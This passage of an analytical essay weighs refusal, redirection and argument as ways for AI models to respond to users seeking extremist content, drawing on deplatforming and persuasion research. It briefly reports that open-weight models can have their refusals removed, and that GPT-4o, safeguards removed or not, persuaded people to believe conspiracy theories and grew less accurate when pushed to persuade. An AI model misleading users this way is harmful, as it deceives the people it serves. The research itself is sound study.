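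Before the removals, people saw an average of 4.9 hateful posts a day, and afterwards they saw nearly half a post fewer. The loss of the removed members' own posts explains only part of this fall, so the audience wasn't simply finding replacements. People who had paid least attention to an organisation improved the most. Those who had viewed its posts most often reacted by viewing and producing more hateful content, but within two months they were below their earlier level.

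Twitter's suspension of about 70,000 accounts after the Capitol attack is harder to interpret. Stefan McCabe and colleagues tracked more than 500,000 users for *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (2024), and found that misinformation circulated less after the suspensions. Among these users, the number sharing material from the QAnon conspiracy movement fell from about 650 to about 200 in two weeks. But the attack itself was also changing people's behaviour, so the researchers couldn't determine how much of the fall the suspensions caused. Misinformation also differs from extremism, though QAnon material is both.

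Buntain and Snegovaya (2025), in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, tracked 1,778 Twitter accounts for two years and scored their ideology by the news sites they shared. The users became more extreme immediately after the post-January 6 suspensions, by about the distance between the *Washington Post* and *HuffPost*, and then drifted back towards the centre. Similar Reddit accounts didn't follow this pattern. About a quarter of the Twitter accounts were no longer active by April 2022, and conservatives were more likely to be among them, which might explain some of the drift.

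On both Facebook and Twitter, the backlash to the bans came early and then faded. Researchers who stopped measuring after a few weeks could easily have concluded that the bans had backfired.

### People who move

Critics worry most about the people who leave. Among the r/The_Donald members whom Horta Ribeiro and colleagues could match by username, the share of toxic posts rose by about 32 per cent after the move, according to software that scores how rude or hostile a post is. For r/Incels the rise was 10 per cent and could be due to chance. Some of the change may have occurred because people could now write what Reddit would have removed, rather than because their views had changed.

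Mitts followed about 30,000 people who had accounts on both Twitter and Gab. Twitter suspended 2,200 of them between September 2020 and February 2021, and 745 of those actively posted on Gab. In the 90 days after their suspension, their Gab posts scored about 17 per cent higher on an index of hate speech. But Gab was becoming more hateful in general. Compared with similar Gab users who had kept their Twitter accounts, the extra increase was about 11 per cent, which could be due to chance. The effect was clearer in the first month, so this backlash may fade as well.

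Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli (2023), in *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media*, found less evidence that bans change what people post. They compared people whom Twitter had banned with people who used both Twitter and Gettr, another permissive network. The two groups posted similar material, but the banned users were more likely to stay on Gettr, seemingly because they had lost Twitter.

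The type of community matters too. Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*, compared banned Reddit communities whose members moved to Voat, a Reddit-like site with few rules. The conspiracy communities held together better than the others. Such moves are also hard to measure. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) found that talk about moving to Voat and activity there could trend in different directions, so announcements of a move are poor evidence that it happened.

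In *Safe havens for hate* (2025), Mitts extended the argument to more than 100 organisations, including the Proud Boys, the Taliban and Islamic State. Because services set different standards, a banned group can organise on those with loose rules while posting milder messages on those with large audiences. *Digital Aftershocks* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the same pattern, with groups recruiting on X and using private channels for more extreme material.

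### Violence offline

None of these studies measured whether a ban prevented or caused violence. Some evidence does link online activity to events offline. *Temporal Analysis of Misinformation on Parler* (2023) cites research in which right-wing activity on Parler preceded right-wing unrest in the same American county, while unrest didn't lead to more activity on Parler. That order suggests the activity may have contributed to the unrest, but organisers also post before rallies they would have held anyway, so it doesn't show that closing Parler made anyone safer.

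Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ask whether it would be an improvement if a community posted half as much but each user became 10 per cent more toxic, and they leave the question open. The answer depends on where attackers come from. If movements mostly recruit them from a wide audience, a smaller audience should mean fewer attacks. But if they come from a small committed core, a ban that drives away casual members and makes the core more extreme could lead to more attacks. The second half of the effectiveness premise is therefore untested even for deplatforming.

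### Removing a supplier and refusing a seeker

Refusals may not reduce how much extremist content people see, even if deplatforming does, because a ban cuts a producer off from an audience, while a refusal turns away one person without restricting the producer.

A ban protects people who would never have looked for the content. In Thomas and Wahedi's study, the biggest improvement was among people with the weakest connection to the hate organisations, who had probably come across the content while scrolling. People who ask an assistant for a manifesto are more like the organisations' keenest followers, or the Parler users who went to Gab, so a refusal affects few of the people who benefit most from deplatforming.

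An assistant's refusal also leaves the material online. If it declines to write the subscriber's daily digest, the subscriber can still open the app and read the posts, and the movement keeps its channels, its leaders and all its other followers. By contrast, when Facebook removed several hundred members of an organisation at once, those who came back under new names had trouble finding one another, and the organisation lost its means of reaching its sympathisers.

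A refusal also does not break up a community. The r/CoonTown members who stayed on Reddit lost a place where other people applauded racist jokes, but a user who is refused in a private conversation with an assistant loses no such audience. If radicalisation needs a network as well as a narrative, refusing to supply a text leaves the network intact and may even give the user a reason to ask its members for a copy.

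One advantage of refusing a document over banning an account is that it should cause less resentment. People who lose an account lose their followers and sometimes their income, and they can become dependent on a fringe service. A user who is refused one document can still use the assistant for everything else. Refusal may still cause some resentment, though. Mitts describes a study by Roberts of Chinese social media users, in which those who had experienced censorship were more likely than others to seek out the censored information. An assistant that refuses a text also tells the user that somebody considers it too powerful to read.

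Of the users who seek extremist content, propagandists are most like the people that online services ban, because both supply content to others. If an assistant refuses to write a propagandist's leaflet, that leaflet stays out of circulation, at least until the propagandist finds another writer. Refusal can also keep a very rare file from a collector, but hardly a famous manifesto.

### Where a refused user can go

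If an assistant refuses, the easiest substitute is a web browser, followed by a different search engine. Williams and Carley (2025), in *How alt-tech users evaluate search engines*, studied people who compare search engines by how well they serve a cause. They found 1,218 comments on 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board from January 2018 to July 2024 that mentioned at least three search engines and recommended one or more. Some users tested whether each engine could find a particular document, for example by searching for "Christchurch manifesto". Others counted how many results agreed with their politics.

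The Russian search engine Yandex was rated best in 322 message board comments, more than any other search engine. Google was rated best in 139 and worst in 298. Google hadn't refused to answer these commenters, but many objected to fact-checks near the top of its results or, often for antisemitic reasons, to Google itself. Committed users may therefore abandon a service over a nudge, even if it never refuses them. The study can't show how common this is, because it covers only about 15 comments a month on one board and doesn't measure how many people switched.

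Permissive assistants exist too. Gab, where many banned Twitter users went, offers one called Arya. Anyone with a suitable computer can also run an open-weight model, which is one that its developer has published for download, and people can remove its refusals. Someone who wants an assistant to provide propaganda or a leaflet without commenting or arguing therefore has several options. We don't know how many users turn to them after a refusal. A browsing panel like the one in the Parler study could provide an estimate by recording which sites people visit in the hour after a refusal.

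A refusal that drives a user to another assistant could do more harm than one that drives them to a website, because a permissive assistant supplies the text and also praises it and answers questions about it. If the mainstream assistant would have summarised the manifesto and pointed out its false claims, the user who leaves gets a worse account of the same document.

One response is for all the main developers to refuse the same things. Coordination sometimes works. *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate* (Stabile, 2025), a review of Mitts's book, describes how members of the white-supremacist Terrorgram Collective began moving from Telegram to a smaller messaging service, TamTam, in late 2022. TamTam removed more than a dozen of their channels. But Mitts warns that such convergence gives a few companies too much power over speech. Among AI developers,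 it would also make the objection from scale much stronger, and it wouldn't affect models that people have already downloaded.

### The case for friction

Defenders of refusal can accept all this and reply that most people aren't determined, and that a small obstacle is enough to stop someone who is merely curious, even if it can't stop a fanatic.

The evidence partly supports bans. HackerNoon's *How Hard Is It to Deplatform Online Hate Communities* describes a campaign that knocked a hate forum offline intermittently for several weeks. Afterwards, the forum's activity and traffic were down by about half. Roughly 87 per cent of casual users left, but half of the core members stayed. Reddit has also tried the lighter measure of quarantining forums, which hides them from search results and puts a warning page in front of them. Anyone can still click through, just as a user refused by an AI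 assistant can still open a browser. According to *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers*, earlier research found that quarantine reduced activity, and especially the number of newcomers, but didn't lastingly reduce toxicity, racism or misogyny inside the forums.

Friction therefore works best on the people who pose the least danger. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a manifesto, of whom 50 admire the attacker and the rest are curious. If a refusal put people off at the same rates as the forum's outages, it would stop about 825 curious people and 25 admirers. Both numbers are probably too high, since a refusal is a far smaller obstacle than weeks of outages. Whether stopping the admirers justifies turning away the curious depends on how the text would have affected those admirers, and the experiments on single exposures give little reason to expect a large effect.

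A better version of the reply starts from Thomas and Wahedi's view that loosely attached people are the most open to influence, since the core is probably already convinced. On that view, it makes sense to concentrate on curious people before they become committed. This is persuasive when an organisation keeps putting its posts in front of people it wants to recruit, but less so for someone who reads one document and moves on, as the student presumably will.

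The inconvenience caused by refusal should matter more for recurring tasks than for single documents. Without a digest, the subscriber has to check each channel by hand every day, and many people would stop within a month or two. Refusal might well reduce the subscriber's reading, but the developer has little standing to refuse this request.

The aggrieved user is in the opposite position. The developer has good reason for concern, but this user has been seeking out such writing for weeks and is unlikely to stop because an assistant refused. A refusal alone would probably send the user to a browser or a more agreeable assistant, neither of which would have the history showing how much the user had changed.

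## Redirecting the user to other material or to people who can help

Redirection gives the assistant something to offer the aggrieved user besides a refusal. It might suggest an interview with someone who left a violent movement, or put the user in touch with a person trained to help. Either could help even if refusal doesn't. Most of the evidence on redirection comes from search engines, where programme organisers knew very little about people beyond what they had typed.

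### The Redirect Method

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, developed the best-known scheme to reach people who were searching for material from Islamic State (ISIS). A policy brief from the Toda Peace Institute describes the basic idea, which is to find existing videos that might sway extremists and show them to people whose searches lead to extremist content. In practice, the organisers:

1. choose search terms that suggest sympathy with a violent group, such as its slogans, and avoid terms that journalists and students would mostly use
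2. pick out existing videos that undercut the group's claims, such as footage of life under its rule or testimony from former members
3. buy adverts that appear beside the search results for those terms and link to the videos
4. count how many people click and how long they watch.

The searcher still gets the ordinary results and can ignore the advert. Using existing videos saves money, and a defector's account is probably more convincing than a government-commissioned film.

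The pilot ran from August 2015 to March 2016, including planning and measurement, according to the Radicalisation Awareness Network (2023), a European Union network of people who work against extremism. Jigsaw reported that about 320,000 people watched half a million minutes of video during the eight weeks the adverts ran. That is a wide reach for a small project, but each person watched only about a minute and a half on average. The company Moonshot has since used the method in more than 39 countries, with a database of over a million keywords.

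Moonshot also ran an American version for people searching for white-supremacist and Islamist material, working with the Anti-Defamation League, a civil rights group. The Washington Institute's *The Search for Extremism* reports on the two organisations' presentation of the results. They wanted to make people less likely to consume extremist propaganda or regard it as legitimate, and to collect data on which propaganda Americans were looking for. The method suits the second aim better, because search records directly show what people look for.

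Todd Helmus and Kurt Klein of RAND, an American research institute, examined the Redirect Method in 2018. They accepted that the adverts could put alternative videos in front of people searching for extremist content. But they argued, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can Online Ads Help Prevent Violent Extremism?*, that organisers should judge such projects by whether they change what potential sympathisers believe or do. A click doesn't show such a change, because it could come from a sympathiser with doubts, a sympathiser looking for an argument, a researcher, or someone who taps whatever is at the top of the page. Watch time is slightly better evidence, but people also watch things that infuriate them.

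The obvious remedy is to withhold the adverts from a random half of the searchers and compare what both halves do next. RAND's *Evaluating Programs That Counter Violent Extremism* observes that programmes against extremism have rarely used randomised trials. *New Models for Deploying Counterspeech* describes a step in that direction, in which Facebook and several charities compared groups of users to see how counter-messages affected a small, high-risk audience for Islamist terrorist content. A second project directed people who searched for neo-Nazi terms to organisations that help people leave such movements. An assistant could do the same, giving the user a person to talk to instead of another video.

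Suitable alternative material is hard to choose. When the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit group, searched YouTube in 2018 for terms connected with ISIS, it found more extremist videos than videos opposing them. In 2021 a redirection scheme turned out to be sending searchers to an anarchist's videos. Someone had presumably approved the videos for their message without checking what else the speaker believed. An assistant that picks alternatives from the open web would run this risk with every request. A list checked by people would be safer, but it would need regular updating, and whoever compiles it would be making political choices on the user's behalf.

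### Whether counter-narratives change minds

Even if the right person watches, the video still has to work. Most of the videos are counter-narratives, which challenge the story an extremist group tells about itself and its enemies.

Bélanger, Nisa and colleagues (2020), in *Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support for ISIS?*, randomly assigned 886 American Muslims to read one of ten short texts. One was a neutral passage about political systems. Each of the other nine paired one of three speakers (the US government, an imam or an ISIS defector) with one of three arguments: that ISIS had brought misery to civilians, that such groups were liars out for power and money, or that the Quran condemns killing. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I would consider joining this group" from 1 to 7.

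Together, the nine messages slightly reduced support for ISIS, but only two clearly did so individually. The defector's attack on the groups' motives lowered support by about 0.8 points, and the imam's account of civilian suffering lowered it by about 0.5.

The researchers were more interested in people at risk of radicalisation, and used "need for closure" as a stand-in for that risk. Need for closure is a dislike of uncertainty that earlier studies had linked to radical views. For five of the nine messages, including all three religious ones, people with a high need for closure supported ISIS more than others did after reading the message, but not after reading the neutral passage. Bélanger and colleagues call this a boomerang effect and advise governments against using counter-narratives. None of the three political messages clearly had this effect.

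Their advice goes further than the evidence. They measured need for closure with two statements, one about enjoying a structured life and the other about disliking unpredictable situations, and many people with no interest in extremism would agree with both. The tests they report show that need for closure mattered more among people who had read a message, but not that a message made high-risk people more supportive of ISIS than they would otherwise have been. The sample was also strange. Half the participants had finished a postgraduate degree, yet their average support for ISIS was 3 out of 7, which may mean that some of them clicked through the survey carelessly.

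Still, backfiring is a greater concern for an assistant than for a poster campaign, because the assistant would show counter-narratives mainly to people who had just asked for extremist content. Bélanger and colleagues suggest that one-to-one conversation might be safer than broadcasting, since it avoids showing susceptible people a message designed for someone else.

Other experiments give slightly more encouraging results, mostly for people who aren't close to violence. Carthy, Doody and colleagues (2020), in *Counter‐narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation*, reviewed 19 studies, 12 of them randomised, and found a small overall effect on risk factors. Stories about members of a disliked group who defied the stereotype reduced hostility towards that group, as did some exercises in which people practised making counter-arguments. Straightforward persuasion had no significant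 effect. The review found no good evidence that counter-narratives reduce the intention to act violently, but few studies had measured it, and the participants were mainly school and university students.

Laboratory messages may also differ from real campaigns, so *A systematic integrative review of counter-messaging communication campaigns targeting terrorism* (Treacy, Reed and Glazzard, 2024) looked for evaluations of campaigns that had run in public or were meant to. It found 30 reports on 25 campaigns and rated 21 of the reports as low quality. Only three had tried to measure changes in attitudes to extremism. Two found no significant difference, and the third found that some attitudes improved while others got worse.

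Many of the campaigns seem to have reached people who already opposed extremist violence. The Redirect Method avoids much of this problem by targeting people based on their searches, and an assistant could avoid more of it because it also sees the rest of the conversation. But researchers have the least evidence that the message works on the people this better targeting would reach.

### The warning on Pornhub

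A project aimed at a different crime has produced better data on what people do after being redirected. In February 2021 the pornography site Pornhub began showing a warning to British users whose search terms suggested an interest in child sexual abuse material. The warning said that such material is illegal and recommended Stop It Now, a free and anonymous service for people worried about their attraction to it. In March 2022 a chatbot began appearing with the warning. It gave scripted answers, and most users replied by pressing buttons.

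*reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) covers the project until August 2023. The table shows how many people who saw the chatbot went on to contact the service.

| Stage | Number | Per 100,000 displays |
|---|---|---|
| Displays of the chatbot | About 2.8 million | 100,000 |
| Requests for more information | 1,656 | 59 |
| Click-throughs to the Stop It Now website | 490 | 18 |
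| Calls and chats with the service, from 46 people | 68 | 2 |

These rates are approximate. The same person could see the chatbot many times, the partners' records of the number of displays ranged from 2.2 million to 2.8 million, and callers didn't always say what had prompted them. Even so, hardly anyone who saw the offer took it up. The project may well have been worth the money, though, if a few of the 46 people stopped looking at abuse material as a result.

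The project looks more successful as a deterrent. In July 2021, when users saw only the warning, 0.101 per cent of searches triggered it. A year later, with the chatbot running, the figure was 0.080 per cent. In July 2023, when the organisers switched the chatbot off for most of the month, the figure rose to 0.088 per cent. This rise is the best evidence that the chatbot itself made a difference, although the organisers had also changed the wording of the warning twice in the preceding two months. Scanlan and colleagues had no data from before the first warning appeared, so they couldn't measure the effect of the warning on its own.

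They also found that 82 per cent of the sessions with a warning had only one, and they suggest that many users stopped searching for the material after seeing the warning. But there are other possible explanations. About 70 per cent of the sessions lasted less than a day, and anyone who typed a suspicious term once by accident would get only one warning, whatever it said. Other users may have decided that Pornhub didn't have what they wanted and gone to another site, which wouldn't appear in the data.

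The chatbot had several practical problems. About half of the typed conversations the researchers examined went badly in some way. People used the chatbot most at around 10 p.m., but the helpline closed by 9 p.m. at the latest. The chatbot's effect also faded, especially after the first three months, perhaps because the same people kept seeing the same message.

An assistant's developer can learn from this that an offer of help can arrive at the moment someone goes looking, and that a person needs to be available to respond at that hour. The deterrent effect is much less likely to carry over to extremist content. Viewing child abuse material is a crime in Britain, and the warning said so, which must have frightened some people into stopping. Most extremist material is legal to read, so an honest assistant usually can't give the same warning. A student can also have a good reason to read a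 manifesto, while nobody looking for child abuse material has a comparable reason.

People who look for the two kinds of material probably also feel differently about doing so. Some of those who contacted Stop It Now wanted help to change, and someone who is ashamed of their searches has a reason to accept help. Someone who admires an attacker may be proud of that admiration and is likely to find the offer of a counsellor ridiculous.

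Pornhub also had an enormous supply of legal videos, and many people who came looking for abuse material stayed to watch those instead. Extremist content is harder to replace, because a historian's essay won't give readers a sense of purpose or somebody to blame if that is what attracts them.

### ThroughLine's referral tool

Assistants already refer some users to people who can help. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired ThroughLine, a New Zealand startup that keeps a list of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries. When an assistant detects signs of a crisis, such as self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder, it passes the user to ThroughLine, which finds a suitable human-run service nearby.

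Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2 April 2026) describes a plan by the contractor, ThroughLine, to extend its work to violent extremism. ThroughLine would build a specialised chatbot with guidance from the Christchurch Call and combine it with referrals to mental health services. Elliot Taylor, the company's founder, said the chatbot would draw on experts rather than on a large language model's general training data.

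The plan was less settled than the first headlines suggested. The original report began by saying that people who show extremist tendencies on ChatGPT "will be directed" to this support, while a later version from Reuters says they "could be directed in the future". Taylor said the company would like to move towards this. ThroughLine was testing the technology but had no release date, and neither it nor the Christchurch Call seems to have published any results by early December 2026. Galen Lamphere-Englund, an adviser to the Call, also hoped to offer the tool to parents and to moderators of gaming forums.

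The design has an advantage over showing people videos. Henry Fraser, an AI researcher at Queensland University of Technology, told Reuters that the idea was good because the problem involves relationships as well as content. If networks help to radicalise someone, a counsellor who keeps in touch offers at least the beginning of a different network. Fraser added that success would depend on the follow-up and the quality of the services. Taylor argues that if an assistant ends the conversation when someone discloses a crisis, nobody else knows it happened and the person may still have no support.

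Referrals in ordinary mental health crises suggest two ways the plan could fail. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research showing that chatbots are good at recognising distress but often fail to direct users to help. Developers can probably fix that fairly easily, but the limited capacity of the services is a harder problem. *Helpline spunout.ie reports rise in AI chatbot referrals of young people* (Casey, 2026) describes an Irish messaging service that is getting more young people from chatbots, who arrive more distressed and take longer to calm down. A volunteer with that workload may not know what to say to someone who admires a mass murderer, and specialists who do are presumably much scarcer than general helplines.

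### What the user should be told

A developer might prefer to redirect people without telling them, because someone who notices an attempt to change their mind may resist it, as Bélanger and colleagues' theory predicts. An unexplained link might therefore do more good than a labelled one.

Evidence from real campaigns suggests otherwise. Treacy and colleagues describe five studies in which viewers expressed anger or distrust towards a campaign's sponsors or channels, and some suspected anti-Islamic propaganda. Secrecy added to the distrust of Say No to Terror, a campaign in the Middle East whose backers never identified themselves. One evaluation concluded that suspicion about its origins might be impossible to overcome. Openness doesn't guarantee trust, and a government's name on a video may put people off. But users talk to one another and compare answers, so a developer should assume that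 they will find out what it conceals.

An assistant has a further reason to be open about redirecting the user. An advert doesn't change the search results, but an assistant could silently replace a movement's latest statement with a critic's account of it. The assistant should tell the user what it has added or replaced, and who produced the new material.

A user who is referred to a human service also needs to know who will find out. Some people who saw the Pornhub warning contacted the helpline in a panic because they thought they were on a watch list or about to go to jail. Users of an extremism service would have better grounds for such fears. Taylor said that ThroughLine hadn't decided whether to alert the authorities about dangerous users. The Irish service that Casey describes brings in the emergency services when it can't calm someone down. An assistant should explain any such policy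 before the user starts talking to the service. Some users will then decline, which is a serious problem when the person is dangerous, but people will soon stop using a service that has a reputation for trapping them.

The assistant can make the offer openly by mentioning what it has noticed in what the user has said, for example that they have sounded much angrier over the past month, and asking whether they would like to talk to someone. It doesn't need to tell the user that they show signs of extremism, which would be an accusation based on a guess.

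### The subscriber and the aggrieved user

Jankowicz reports that some test conversations in the Christchurch Call's benchmark of 11 chatbots are mainly about seeking information, while others are mainly about expressing a grievance. Referral makes much more sense for the second kind. But the benchmark can't show whether people would accept a referral, because its users are simulated, as Windeler and Rice explain in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*

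The subscriber is seeking information. Wanting a lawful movement's posts doesn't suggest that this person needs a counsellor, and offering one would be insulting. The assistant could offer once to add independent reporting on the movement to the digest, and some subscribers would say yes. If this one says no, the assistant should deliver the digest as requested. Attaching a counter-narrative every morning would probably achieve little, since people quickly tired of the Pornhub chatbot. It might also persuade the subscriber that the movement is right about who controls the technology.

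The aggrieved user is the best of the five candidates for redirection, and should be referred to a person rather than a video. Counter-narratives have the weakest record with people who are already committed, and a lecture from a former extremist is easy to dismiss. Help with the original grievance may be more welcome. Someone who began by complaining about an unfair dismissal might talk to an employment adviser long before approaching a programme for people leaving extremist movements. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it is easy to try and doesn't require the user to admit to being an extremist.

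Unlike the Pornhub chatbot, an assistant with memory can also check that a service is open before suggesting it, help the user write the first message, and ask a few days later how it went. It should offer this help whether or not it fetches the attackers' writing, because a user who gets a refusal and a helpline number together may see the number as part of the punishment.

Going by the Pornhub figures, the user will probably turn down the offer the first time. The assistant still has to say something about the attackers the user just praised.

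## Arguing with the user

Whether or not the assistant supplies the attackers' writing, it can tell the aggrieved user that the attackers were wrong and explain why. Experiments with AI since 2024 suggest that this kind of argument may be more effective than many psychologists would have expected, at least about conspiracy theories. In their view, people hold conspiracy theories and similar beliefs to satisfy needs, such as a need for certainty or belonging, so facts shouldn't make much difference.

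### The 2024 experiment

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, paid American volunteers to talk to GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. Each participant:

1. described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it
2. rated their confidence, from 0 to 100, in the model's one-sentence summary of the theory
3. exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which took about eight minutes
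4. rated the summary again.

For about 60 per cent of participants, the researchers gave the model each person's reasons and told it to argue against the theory. The others discussed an unrelated topic, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions.

In the first of two experiments, arguing with the model reduced belief by 16.8 points more than the unrelated conversation did, and in the second by 12.3 points more. Belief fell by about a fifth of its starting level in both. In the first experiment, 27 per cent of those who argued with the model ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 per cent of the others. The researchers contacted these participants again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant recovery in belief.

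A professional fact-checker reviewed a sample of 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 as true and one as misleading. The conversation didn't significantly reduce belief among the few participants who had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme.

*Science*, which published the study, later issued an expression of concern. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand corrected their data archive in September 2026. The main analyses now include 2,044 people, down from 2,190, and still show a fall of about 20 per cent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments, according to Retraction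 Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The main finding therefore looks sound, although the detailed figures above come from the original version.

### What made it work

The model was polite, fluent and apparently neutral, and any of these qualities might have explained its success. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested such explanations on 2,193 people by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. The conversation still worked when they:

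- warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds
- presented the conversation as a debate
- told the model to inform people rather than persuade them
- halved the length of its replies
- replaced the conversation with a single message tailored to the participant.

The effect shrank substantially only when the researchers told the model to persuade people without using evidence or reasoning. The source of the evidence doesn't seem to matter. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) reports an experiment in which the conversations worked whether people saw the AI as a machine or as a person.

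Antisemitic conspiracy theories are much closer to extremism than beliefs about the moon landing are. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues studied 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one such theory. Some believed in the "Great Replacement", a supposed plot to replace white populations. The Christchurch attacker named his manifesto after it. People had very different reasons for believing this theory, and 60 per cent of the claims offered in its support were each made by only one participant. A prepared rebuttal would have missed many of those claims, but a model can respond to whatever the person says.

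Arguing with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced participants' belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.1 points more than an unrelated conversation did. The researchers told a third group only that their belief had been identified as a dangerous conspiracy theory, which reduced it by about 4 points. Among those who argued with the model, average belief fell from 82 to 67 and was back up to 70 about a month later. About half of the effect remained at that point on the researchers' main measure, which accounts for changes in the other groups.

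The conversations didn't improve attitudes towards Jews overall. But among the 266 participants who started with an unfavourable view, those who argued with the model ended up about 7 points more favourable, on a 100-point scale, than those who had the unrelated conversation. The effect on belief was weaker among the most antisemitic participants.

AI can also help when there isn't much evidence to cite. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Among people who talked with the model, belief in conspiracy theories about these events fell by about 7 points more than in a control group. The conversations also worked better than a list of the known facts. In the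 Trump experiment, the model relied less on evidence than in the earlier studies and more on urging caution while little was known.

### Persuasion in both directions

The same ability can also make people believe conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans each talk to a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The model argued either for the theory or against it. Three of the four experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

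| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |

The standard safeguards made almost no difference. Telling the model to be accurate reduced its ability to mislead people by about two-thirds and had little effect on its ability to correct them. The drop was partly because the model sometimes ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. But it could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out the context. In the fourth experiment, three newer models from other companies also argued persuasively both for and against the theories, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote them.

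Participants in the first experiment found the model that argued for the theory more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against it, and they rated its arguments as stronger. When an honest assistant competes with a permissive one, the user may well prefer the one that misleads them. But after a second conversation that rebutted the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start.

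*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of AI persuasion, had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 ordinary political issues. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence were 27 per cent more persuasive than models simply told to be persuasive. Giving a model information about the user, such as their age, politics and reasons for their view, added less than one percentage point to its persuasive effect. An assistant's memory of someone's private life may therefore add little to its arguments, although the researchers didn't test memory built up over years of conversations.

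Hackenburg and colleagues also found that conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message. That seems to conflict with *Just the Facts*, in which a single message was enough. The most likely explanation is that the message in *Just the Facts* addressed the reader's own reasons, which a general essay on the issue can't do.

Models became less accurate when the researchers pushed them to be more persuasive. With one version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate when the instructions emphasised information, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent. The false claims don't seem to explain the persuasion, because telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive.

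A developer should therefore train or instruct its assistant to be accurate rather than to win arguments, and accept however persuasive that makes it. For conspiracy theories, this seems to reduce persuasion very little.

### People drawn to violent movements

The volunteers in these experiments resemble the aggrieved user in some ways. Many held their beliefs strongly, and some of those beliefs appear in manifestos. In *Author Correction*, a notice correcting an earlier article, Thomas, Stothard and colleagues describe an association across 21 countries between anti-immigration conspiracy beliefs and support for violent action against immigration. But an association can't show that changing the belief would change the support for violence.

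The evidence on committed believers is mixed. In the 2024 experiments, people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview moved by only about 6 points. But in *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election and found that the strongest believers changed the most. Perhaps strength of belief matters less than how much of a person's life is built around it. Costello and colleagues say they don't know whether their method would work on people who are active in conspiracy groups.

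People in violent movements also differ from these volunteers in what they believe. A manifesto usually combines a factual claim, such as that a secret plot exists, with the moral claim that killing is a justified response. The experiments mainly tested arguments against factual claims. Someone could stop believing in the plot but still hate the people blamed for it, or hold on to both the belief and the hatred because their friends do. If radicalisation depends on a need for purpose and a network as well as a narrative, a good argument addresses only the narrative.

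There is almost no direct evidence on violence. The conversations after Kirk's death had no effect on support for political violence, but support was already so low that it could hardly have fallen. In the second 2024 experiment, people's intention to join protests in support of their theory fell slightly, but the drop could be due to chance. Blasiak's 2026 review, *The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE*, describes the benefits of using chatbots to prevent violent extremism as largely untested. Dukić and colleagues tested conversations about extremism, but Slachmuijlder's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* points out that they assessed the chatbots' replies and not changes in people.

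Argument would probably weaken some of the aggrieved user's false beliefs, but there is much less reason to expect it to prevent an attack. It could also backfire, as Bélanger and colleagues thought some counter-narratives did. There was no sign of this on average in the AI experiments, but a few unusual people could still have been harmed.

### Whether the assistant has any business arguing

Even if arguing works, a company that adds an argument to a requested document is using its influence on someone who didn't ask for a debate. That influence is considerable. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, top performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. A leading assistant could also use the same arguments on hundreds of millions of people. A subscriber who paid for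 a digest could fairly complain about getting political canvassing.

Defenders of arguing back might reply that the assistant would do it openly. This deals with the charge of manipulation, since the conversations in *Just the Facts* still worked when people knew their purpose. Open argument therefore passes the test for nudges, which is whether the influence would still work if the user knew about it. But users may still not want their assistant to argue with them, even openly.

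They might also point out that the assistant's claims would be accurate. Accuracy helps because the user can check factual claims, but the assistant could still select facts to suit the developer. Accuracy also helps only when the disagreement is about facts, such as a false crime figure, and not when it is about whether a country should admit fewer migrants.

Chatbots can still shift political views. In *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) had chatbots argue against the most polarised political views of 1,035 participants, and those views became less polarised. Some people would welcome this, but a developer that did it uninvited to supporters of a lawful movement would be choosing which political views adults should hold less firmly. It has no more right to do that than to withhold the movement's posts.

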